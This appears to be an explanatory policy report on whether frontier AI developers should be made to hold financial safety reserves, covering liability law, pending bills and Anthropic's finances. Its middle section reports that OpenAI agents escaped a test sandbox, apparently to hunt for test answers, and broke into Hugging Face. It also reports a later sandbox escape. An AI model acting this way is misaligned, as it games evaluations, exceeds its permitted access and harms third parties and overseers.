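# Mandated safety reserves for AI developers: what should count towards them

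## What is a mandated safety reserve, and has anyone proposed one for AI developers?

A mandated safety reserve is money, or a commitment to provide money, that the law would require a frontier AI developer to hold for safety work and the costs of incidents. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of December 2026, no government appears to require them to hold such a reserve. Similar requirements have applied in other industries for decades. Mining companies post money for cleaning up their sites, and owners of nuclear plants must show that they could pay for an accident. The general legal term is financial assurance, which means proof that a firm can pay for harm or clean-up it may cause.

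A reserve could serve three purposes. The first is to fund safety work, such as research, testing, monitoring and security. These are monthly expenses, and a reserve would matter most when a developer runs short of cash and is tempted to cut safety staff. The second is to fund incident response. When a model does something dangerous, the developer may have to shut it down, pay investigators, warn the people affected and repair the damage, and some of this may need to happen within hours. The third is to compensate victims, which happens much later and can cost far more. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face. California's Attorney General didn't sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents until November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to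 halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and any damages would be awarded later still.

Money spent or held in a way that suits one purpose can be useless for another. A developer can't use money it spent on research this year to compensate a victim who wins in court three years from now, and it can't pay its monitoring team with money locked in a compensation trust.

### What could count

Three kinds of resource could count towards the reserve, and a household's preparations for a fire can include all three. The first is readily available funds, such as the household's savings account. These are cash, or assets that the owner can sell within days at little loss, that no one else has a claim on. The second is contingent commitments, which are promises to provide money if a stated event occurs. Home insurance is one example. Others are guarantees from parent companies and letters of credit,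 in which a bank undertakes to pay when someone presents the right documents. The third is safety spending, such as the smoke alarms the household bought last year. For a developer, this means money already spent, or budgeted, on safety research, testing, monitoring or security. The alarms may well do more good than the savings or the insurance, since they can keep a small fire small, but the money spent on them is no longer available for a hotel room after a fire.

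The face amount of an asset or commitment is its stated size, which may be more than it would pay under stress. Financial regulators often allow for this by applying a haircut, a percentage deducted from the face amount. With a haircut of 30 per cent, shares worth $100 million today would count as $70 million. If a developer goes bankrupt, its lenders and suppliers will also claim the money in its ordinary accounts, so victims are safer if the reserve is bankruptcy-remote, meaning that the developer's other creditors cannot take it. The usual way to arrange this is to hold the reserve in a trust.

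### The judgment-proof problem and wrong-way risk

The main reason to make a firm hold money in advance is that it may not be able to pay for harm it causes, even if a court orders it to. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it less. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

In an invented example, a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The precaution reduces expected harm by $400 million (4 per cent of $10 billion), so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But the developer can lose at most its $1 billion, so its own expected saving is only $40 million and it does better by skipping the precaution. Such a firm compares the cost of a precaution with Δp × min(H, A),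 where Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident, H is the harm and A is the firm's assets, whereas society should compare the cost with Δp × H.

Wrong-way risk, a term from banking, is the risk that an asset or promise in the reserve will lose value in the same event that makes it necessary. The clearest example would be a reserve made up of the developer's own shares, because news of a catastrophic failure would increase claims and lower the share price at the same time. A promise from a rival developer could fail in a similar way if both companies' models had the same flaw.

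### The list in California's driverless-car law

Financial assurance laws need to list what counts, because a law that only required firms to be able to pay would leave that open to dispute. California's list for testing autonomous vehicles is very short. Under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, a manufacturer must provide an instrument of insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million before it starts testing on public roads. A surety bond is another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer does not, after which that company can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Self-insurance means that the state accepts the manufacturer's own finances as sufficient.

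These options have the same face amount but differ in almost every other way. Insurance and surety bonds are contingent commitments from outsiders, who should still be able to pay if the manufacturer is failing. Self-insurance depends on the manufacturer's own finances, so it is worth least in that case. Safety spending doesn't count towards the $5 million, so a company gets no credit for better sensors or better-trained test drivers, however many crashes they prevent.

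The parallel with AI is reasonable up to a point. In both cases a handful of companies are trying out a new technology, and some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it. But the car rule is tied to a testing permit, so the state can ask for proof when a company applies, and California does not license frontier AI models. The car rule's $5 million is also a poor guide to the amount an AI developer should hold. Insurers have a century of data on road crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI accidents from which to pick a figure, and $5 million is only 1 per cent of the annual revenue at which California starts to treat a frontier developer as "large".

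### What the enacted AI laws require

That revenue threshold comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, summarises the duties it creates. The Act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

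None of these duties requires a developer to hold money. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation punishes a breach but sets nothing aside for victims. A reserve could use SB 53's enforcement, though, because a developer is legally bound by the commitments in its framework. If it wrote a reserve into that framework, it would presumably face a penalty for failing to maintain it. But a penalty of that size might not deter a developer from spending a reserve of several hundred million dollars.

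New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting window to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. Illinois added audits in 2026 with SB 315, which a California Senate release describes as the nation's first law requiring third-party safety auditors. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills in September 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under SB 813 the state will designate independent organisations to assess new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Going by their published descriptions, these laws rely on disclosure, reporting and audits. None of them creates a reserve, though auditors of this kind could check one if it existed.

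The European Union has come closer to a duty to fund safety work. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to resourcing their risk management teams appropriately and giving their model evaluators adequate staff and computing power. The code does not define "appropriately" as an amount, and a company could meet the duty in full without holding any money in reserve. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "liability and redress" as one of ten gaps in the rules for AI.

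Bills in the United States Congress follow the same pattern as the state laws. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) nor *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions a financial requirement in it. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. According to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Depending on its final wording, it could also determine whether states may require a reserve.

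### The nearest proposals

In October 2026 a Californian state senator, Josh Becker, announced a Frontier AI Safety Act. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, the bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW gives no percentage, and "a percentage of research" could refer to dollars, staff or computing power. Becker cannot introduce the bill until legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

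Becker's proposal is the closest any named legislator has come to a mandated safety reserve, but it covers only one of the three purposes. It would oblige developers to keep spending on safety, but it would not set aside money for an incident or for victims. Because the required spending is a percentage of the research budget, a developer in financial trouble that halved that budget would also halve its required safety spending, at a time when its models might need more monitoring.

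The same month, as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public, an essay on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, made a more sweeping demand. It urged Congress to halt public offerings by frontier developers until it had enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and "financial backstops". The proposed licence would require "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms". Limited liability contributes to the judgment-proof problem by capping shareholders' losses at what they invested, and the essay argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that someone insures, regulates or otherwise compensates for the harm a firm can do.

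The essay offers a partial list, since insurance and compensation funds are two of the candidates described above, but it gives no amounts and no rule for deciding which harms are plausible. It also acknowledges that its own remedies (bonds, insurance and compensation funds) all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do for an existential catastrophe. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a reserve as a substitute for the power to stop a dangerous model. It applies much less to a break-in at another company, where the victims have ordinary losses that money would cover.

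The clearest insurance clause is older. It comes from the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published in April 2024 as a draft for Congress to borrow from (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The act would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskier AI systems, and a developer would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the trained model and for deploying it. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the text, the blogger thezvi found two provisions about insurance. The agency could make insurance a condition of a permit, a power that he welcomed, and it would score each application partly on the applicant's plan for securing liability insurance "or otherwise mitigating risks". The agency could therefore have required insurance but would not have had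 to, and the scoring would have accepted other kinds of mitigation in its place. This is one of the few AI policy drafts that touches on what counts, and its wording leaves the answer to the agency.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has instead written a model state bill on liability, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It has no insurance, bond or reserve clause, even though its findings describe harm too large for any victim or downstream company to absorb or insure against. The findings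 leave open whether the developer could absorb it.

The ARCH Act also makes the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the developer that modified a model went bankrupt, the developer of the underlying model would still have to pay. This doesn't help the victims of a company that built its model alone.

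The clause on indemnities could make matters worse, because it voids any contract that obliges someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The findings suggest the clause is aimed at business contracts that push liability onto customers. But an insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify, so read literally, the clause would void that too. A court might well read it more narrowly, but a legislature that wanted insurance to count towards a reserve would be wise to add an exception.

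New law is most likely to come from California's own plans. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), covers state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Neither the summary nor CalMatters' longer list includes a reserve, a bond or compulsory insurance.

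One recommendation would raise money for a different purpose, by adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay their auditors and spending the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing service. Earlier in the year, Newsom had asked the same agency, in an executive order, for options that might include directing part of AI companies' revenue to "beneficial deployments of AI", and the law firm Reed Smith noted that a mandatory version could amount to a state levy. A levy would take money from the developer for public projects, so it would not help that developer respond to an incident, and victims would have no particular claim on the money. The shutdown power arguably strengthens the case for a reserve, because an order to switch off a company's main product would cut its income just as the bills from the incident began to arrive.

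None of the recommendations is law yet. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that a Californian law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, and the same timetable would apply to Becker's bill. The legislature could move faster with an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and takes effect when signed. The governor could also call a special session, where laws need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to follow through on the November plan.

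## What costs would a reserve have to pay, and could developers pay them today?

The costs of an AI incident can continue for years. They start with the emergency response in the first days and end with damages. In between, the companies and people harmed have to repair their systems, and a developer that suspends training or withdraws a product may have less income for months while it still has to pay its staff and suppliers. The table gives the timing of each cost, who receives the money and the nearest public figure for its size. These figures are all proxies, because no developer or victim appears to have published the measured cost of a safety incident.

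| Cost | When it falls due | Who receives the money | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and investigation | Hours to days | Security staff and outside investigators, at the developer and at the victim | None |
| Repair for affected third parties | Weeks to months | Companies and people whose systems or data the model damaged | $100 million of computing power, which Hugging Face requested from OpenAI |
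| Safety work and lost revenue during a pause | Months | Safety staff, cloud suppliers, landlords | $5.9 billion a month in compute and infrastructure bills at Anthropic |
| Damages, penalties and settlements | Years | Claimants, their lawyers, the state | $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement |

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws when the agents escaped their sandbox, an environment with no intended connection to the outside world. According to Hugging Face's investigators, cited in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents seem to have inferred that the platform might hold the answers to the test and searched for them there. The agents spent about two and a half days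 inside Hugging Face's systems, and the investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face paid for the initial response to the attack. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* reports that Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion by 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 21 July. OpenAI's employees were unaware of the attack for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to process the attack code because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. However quickly OpenAI could have drawn on a reserve, it could only have used it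 to reimburse Hugging Face later, because neither company appears to have known at the time that OpenAI was responsible.

OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and does not appear to have published the cost. A later episode suggests that developers must pay for some containment before an incident. In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped from another sandbox during a training run. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. An automatic shut-off or more reviewers on duty might have shortened those two hours, but money that became available after the alarm would not have.

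The damage at Hugging Face seems to have been small. The company said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the kind of test OpenAI was running, and it reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The only public dollar figure comes from its chief executive, Clément Delangue, who asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. Jacobs explains that Delangue wanted developers and researchers to use it to build cyber defences. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the break-in cost Hugging Face.

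On 3 September OpenAI pledged $1 billion for cyberdefence, ten times what Delangue requested. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the pledge consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, with training and technical support, and operators of essential services in the United States get priority. This would not help a company that needed cash to rebuild its servers. It also probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, since a company can usually supply its own product for less than the list price.

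Delangue decided not to sue. He told CNN that Hugging Face, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A victim that can't afford to go to court may get nothing even from a developer with plenty of money. For losses of this size, a reserve would help victims most if they could claim on it without first winning a lawsuit.

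California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the remedies the state wants: court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

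The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those occasions as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack the same way, they would total $88 million. Having to surrender profits could cost more, but there is no such formula for calculating the amount. Civil penalties go to public funds, so even a complete victory for California might bring Hugging Face very little.

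A developer could face other claims at the same time. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases concern medical advice, children and mental health rather than escaped agents, but any payouts would come from the same funds unless the law restricted the reserve to particular kinds of harm.

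### A large legal payout and the $1 billion marker

Anthropic's copyright settlement is a better example of how a developer pays a large legal bill. Authors sued the company in August 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, in instalments over about two years. Some of the money may therefore arrive three years after the authors sued, even though the case settled before trial.

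Anthropic became far more able to afford this settlement within a year. It closed a $13 billion funding round in the month of the settlement, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm. The settlement was equal to more than a tenth of that new money. By 30 September 2026, it was equal to about 1 per cent of the company's cash and short-term investments. A reserve requirement based on a developer's finances in one year could be badly out of date by the next.

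The settlement is a much less useful guide to the cost of a safety incident. The copying was over when the two sides negotiated, and lawyers could count the books and multiply by a price. An agent that disabled a payment network would cause losses to thousands of businesses that had no contract with the developer, and establishing who had lost what might take years.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. No public loss data exist for AI incidents that severe. The copyright settlement was larger than $1 billion, but it doesn't show how often an AI system will cause a catastrophe or how much one would cost. A legislature that wanted the reserve to cover catastrophes would have to base its estimates on hypothetical scenarios or on the records of other industries.

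### What Anthropic holds and what it owes

Anthropic's ability to pay is easier to assess than any other independent developer's because Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. A company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November, and the figures differ between versions.

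On 30 June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its original S-1. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

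The amendment of 2 November brought the figures up to 30 September. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion that it could borrow under existing credit facilities. Operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those months, of which $94.3 billion was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that investors could convert into shares, and the charge recorded the increase in the notes' value as the company's valuation rose.

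Anthropic then expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to business partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Together with the September balance, this makes about $237 billion, assuming the company has spent none of it since.

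Anthropic's commitments are far larger. The amendment of 10 November gives a total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month. The total had been $895.4 billion eight days earlier. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that neither total includes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

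Lower figures from the press are still in circulation. On 29 September, Reuters reported a minimum of $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft. The original S-1 left the table of contractual obligations blank, and on 26 October MarketWatch added up individual deals and got a total of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, since the Reuters figure reflects an earlier disclosure and a different reporting basis. The figures from the November amendments are better evidence than either.

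Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and reported that most of the agreements could not be cancelled. No comparable percentage seems to be public for the $900.9 billion total. If 80 per cent also applied to the payments due by September 2027, about $57 billion of the $70.7 billion would be unavoidable in an emergency, though payments due so soon may well be harder to cancel than later ones.

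Some large contracts can be cancelled early. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Cancelling in a crisis would save Anthropic $15 billion a year, but it would still owe $3.75 billion for the notice period. SpaceX could also cancel, possibly when Anthropic needed the capacity to keep serving customers.

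The bills grow after 2027. In the version of 2 November, Anthropic expected to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031, with $69.8 billion of that in the first 12 months. The remaining $377.7 billion falls within three and a quarter years, or roughly $116 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated from the contracts themselves that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company is relying on growth to pay these bills, and it may well get that growth, since its revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters.

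### What a pause would cost

"Pause" can mean that a developer stops training new models or that it withdraws models from customers, and the costs are very different. A developer that only stops training can keep selling its existing products. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on the computing power to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the rest of its $8.9 billion compute bill went on training, research and internal use. During a training pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of that capacity, but it would also still have revenue from customers, so it could probably manage for a few months without drawing on a reserve.

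If Anthropic withdrew every product, it would lose about $184 million of revenue a day at the third-quarter rate, or $5.5 billion in 30 days. A reserve would need to cover the bills that continued, which means $5.9 billion a month for computing and infrastructure, plus salaries. It would not need to replace all the lost revenue, because Anthropic would not owe that money to anyone. Six months of the computing and infrastructure bills alone would come to about $35 billion. Anthropic could pay that today from its own $237 billion and have about $200 billion left before its other expenses. It might find the same pause much harder to afford in 2029, with annual commitments of around $116 billion and less cash in the bank.

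Milder restrictions also cost money. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and the company would have had to give up at least some of it to enforce its rules fully. OpenAI slowed its development in August, after the Hugging Face attack, but does not appear to have published what the slowdown cost.

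The largest cost of a long pause might be the permanent loss of customers, which no reserve could cover. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". But Anthropic has committed to spending that only makes sense if its revenue keeps growing, and its customers can switch to a rival. thezvi concluded from the S-1 that the company would not slow down on its own and wanted the whole industry to do so together. If that is right, a reserve that paid Anthropic's bills for six months would remove one reason not to pause, but the company would still fear losing customers permanently.

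### What is known about OpenAI

Much less is public about OpenAI's finances. It submitted a confidential S-1 in June but has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), and it has not published audited accounts. The Information, a technology news site, reported revenue of roughly $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122 per cent. Augment, which relays those figures in *Anthropic's S-1*, cautions that they are unaudited and may use different definitions from Anthropic's. Augment holds a position in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the comparison.

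If accurate, the figures imply an operating loss of about $7 billion in three months. They suggest that OpenAI depended on investors to cover its running costs in early 2026, and a serious incident could make investors hesitate. The figures are also more than six months old and may be out of date, since Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of the year. They are not enough to work out how large a claim OpenAI could pay today. A reserve law would need to give the regulator access to audited accounts of developers' cash and commitments, including those of private companies.

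### Could the large developers pay?

Researchers disagree about whether large developers need a reserve at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense of having too few assets to pay damages. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper. He lists other things that discourage frontier developers from taking enough care. Safety research has high upfront costs, and much of its benefit goes to competitors. Companies believe they are in a race for survival, so they put too little of their research effort into safety. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of them all, but no single company has enough reason to prevent that damage. Young companies backed by venture capital also tend to be overconfident.

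Advocates of shared liability assume that no single firm could pay for a catastrophe, so they would make other developers pay what the responsible one could not. Anthropic's prospectus gives them some support. It warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

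Both positions can be correct, because they concern different amounts of harm. A loss of $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, is less than 1 per cent of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held on 30 September. A loss of $10 billion is less than two months of its compute and infrastructure bills. A loss of $200 billion would use up most of what it held after the listing and leave it unable to pay its suppliers for long, and a loss of $1 trillion is more than four times its cash.

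The formula for a firm's incentive to take precautions, Δp × min(H, A), where H is the harm and A is the firm's assets, gives the same answer. If Anthropic's assets are $237 billion, it has the full incentive to prevent a $10 billion accident, but it would count only $237 billion, or about 24 per cent, of the harm from a $1 trillion accident. Trout's conclusion fits the smaller accident, while the advocates of shared liability are thinking of the larger one.

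Market value complicates what belongs in A. On its first day of trading, Anthropic had a market value of around $2 trillion, all of which its shareholders could lose. The company may therefore have a stronger incentive to avoid a catastrophe than if it could lose only its cash. But a court can't use market value to compensate victims. Anthropic could raise the money by selling new shares, though it would be selling them after the disaster, when investors would pay much less. Because of this wrong-way risk, a developer can have strong reasons to be careful and still be unable to pay if something goes wrong.

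Anthropic's cash isn't set aside for anyone. In a bankruptcy, victims would generally have to share it with the company's cloud suppliers. The suppliers' claims for years of service sold in advance could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, even after a court reduced them to account for capacity the suppliers could rent to someone else. Bond investors already see some risk of default. Anthropic has one of the largest cash balances in the world, but its bonds are rated BB+, which thezvi notes is one notch below investment grade.

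The balance also may not last. Understanding AI argues that Anthropic will easily meet its commitments if revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, but could struggle if demand for its products is nearly saturated. A regulator that checked the company's accounts in December 2026 would find enough money to pay a $10 billion claim many times over. But if growth then stalled, several years of payments at around $116 billion a year could use up that money before a victim's case reached judgment.

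Smaller developers could run out of money much sooner. A company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would need two years of revenue to pay for a $1 billion loss, even if it had no other expenses. A less capable model might be less likely to cause such a loss, but thousands of companies depend on Hugging Face's platform, and a small developer's agents could attack it too.

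## Should money spent on safety research and security count?

A developer required to hold $10 billion in reserve could argue, with good reason, that the money would do more good if spent on preventing incidents. In the earlier hypothetical example, a $200 million precaution reduced expected harm by $400 million. Putting that $200 million into a reserve would have helped the victims of an accident, but it would not have prevented one, except perhaps by making the developer more careful.

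Prevention can also deal with harms that money cannot repair. Compensation cannot bring back the dead or recover every copy of a model's stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers also seem to spend far less on safety than on making their models more capable. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the ratio of capability spending to safety spending at between tens and hundreds to one in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review. A reserve requirement could leave the public worse off if it led a developer to cut its safety budget. That is a more serious worry for a small developer than for one with as much cash as Anthropic.

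The main objection is that money already spent cannot pay for a later accident. A reserve only has to pay out when prevention has failed. A developer that spent $4 billion on safety and still caused a $10 billion accident would owe as much as one that had spent nothing, and would have $4 billion less to pay with.

Safety spending can reduce the likely bills, though. Suppose a regulator wants the reserve to cover the worst loss it expects in a hundred years. If better monitoring halves the frequency of losses of every size, the reserve only needs to cover the smaller loss that used to be the worst expected in fifty years. So in principle a developer that has reduced its risk should hold less, but without a record of AI losses, a regulator would be guessing how much to lower the reserve for $4 billion of safety spending.

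### Three ways to treat safety spending

A law could count safety spending towards the reserve dollar for dollar. It could make safety spending a separate duty with no effect on the reserve. Or it could give partial credit for verified spending, but not let the required reserve fall below a floor. The table shows what a developer would have to hold under each rule if the starting requirement were $10 billion, and if the partial-credit rule gave 25 cents per dollar and set the floor at $7 billion.

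| Verified safety spending | Reserve if spending counts in full | Reserve if spending is a separate duty | Reserve with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| $12 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| $20 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $7 billion |

Counting safety research and security spending in full is the simplest rule but the worst for victims, because a developer could meet the whole requirement that way and hold nothing in reserve. A separate duty to spend on safety avoids this, but the developer has to fund both. It also doesn't lower the required reserve for a company that has made itself much safer.

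Partial credit is a compromise under which the developer must hold max(F, R − cS), where R is the starting requirement, c the credit per dollar, S the verified spending and F the floor. In the example, $4 billion of spending earns $1 billion of credit and lowers the requirement to $9 billion. Spending beyond (R − F)/c, which here is $3 billion divided by 0.25, or $12 billion, earns no further credit.

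This credit is a much weaker incentive than it looks. For each dollar spent on safety, it lets the developer take 25 cents of its own money out of the reserve and use it for something else. If money in the reserve earns 5 percentage points a year less than the developer could make elsewhere, that saves the developer 1.25 cents a year. On $4 billion of spending, the saving is $50 million a year, whereas a 25 per cent tax credit would be worth $1 billion.

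The law would also have to set how long credit lasts. If it lasts for one year, the developer has to keep spending to keep its discount, but it may have to put money back into the reserve just when falling revenue forces it to cut its safety budget. If credit accumulates, a developer spending $4 billion a year reaches the floor after three years and gains nothing from spending more. It could then close its safety team and keep the discount. Annual credit seems better, perhaps averaged over two or three years so that the requirement doesn't jump.

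The credit benefits the public only if it changes what developers do. Imagine that a developer faces a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and that the credit persuades it to spend $12 billion, which halves the chance. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million. The reserve would be $3 billion short if the accident happened, so the expected shortfall rises from zero to $30 million (1 per cent of $3 billion), and the public is better off overall. But if the developer would have spent the $12 billion anyway, the credit adds the $30 million expected shortfall and no extra safety. With an incentive of about a cent on the dollar, developers would probably have done much of the credited spending anyway.

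### California's wildfire law kept the two duties apart

California faced a similar choice in 2019, after power lines had started several of the state's most destructive fires. The findings in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) describe a major electric utility that was on criminal probation and had filed for bankruptcy. The legislature wanted safer power lines and money for future victims, and it made the utilities responsible for both.

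The law created a Wildfire Fund for victims. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of the bill, *AB 1054* (2019), the three largest utilities would together contribute $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year, while customers would pay a separate charge on their bills. Pacific Gas & Electric's expected share was 64.2 per cent, which works out at about $4.8 billion at the start and $193 million a year. The fund pays only for damage above $1 billion in a calendar year, or above the insurance the utility must carry if that is higher.

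The same utilities also had to invest $5 billion in preventive safety work without earning a return on equity. A utility normally earns a regulated profit on what its shareholders invest in equipment. If regulators allowed a 10 per cent return and shareholders funded half of a $1 billion project, the profit would be $50 million a year. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications describe the rule as a ban on adding each company's share of the $5 billion to its equity rate base, the pool of investment on which it earns that profit. Customers could still repay the cost through bonds, so shareholders gave up the profit rather than the whole $5 billion.

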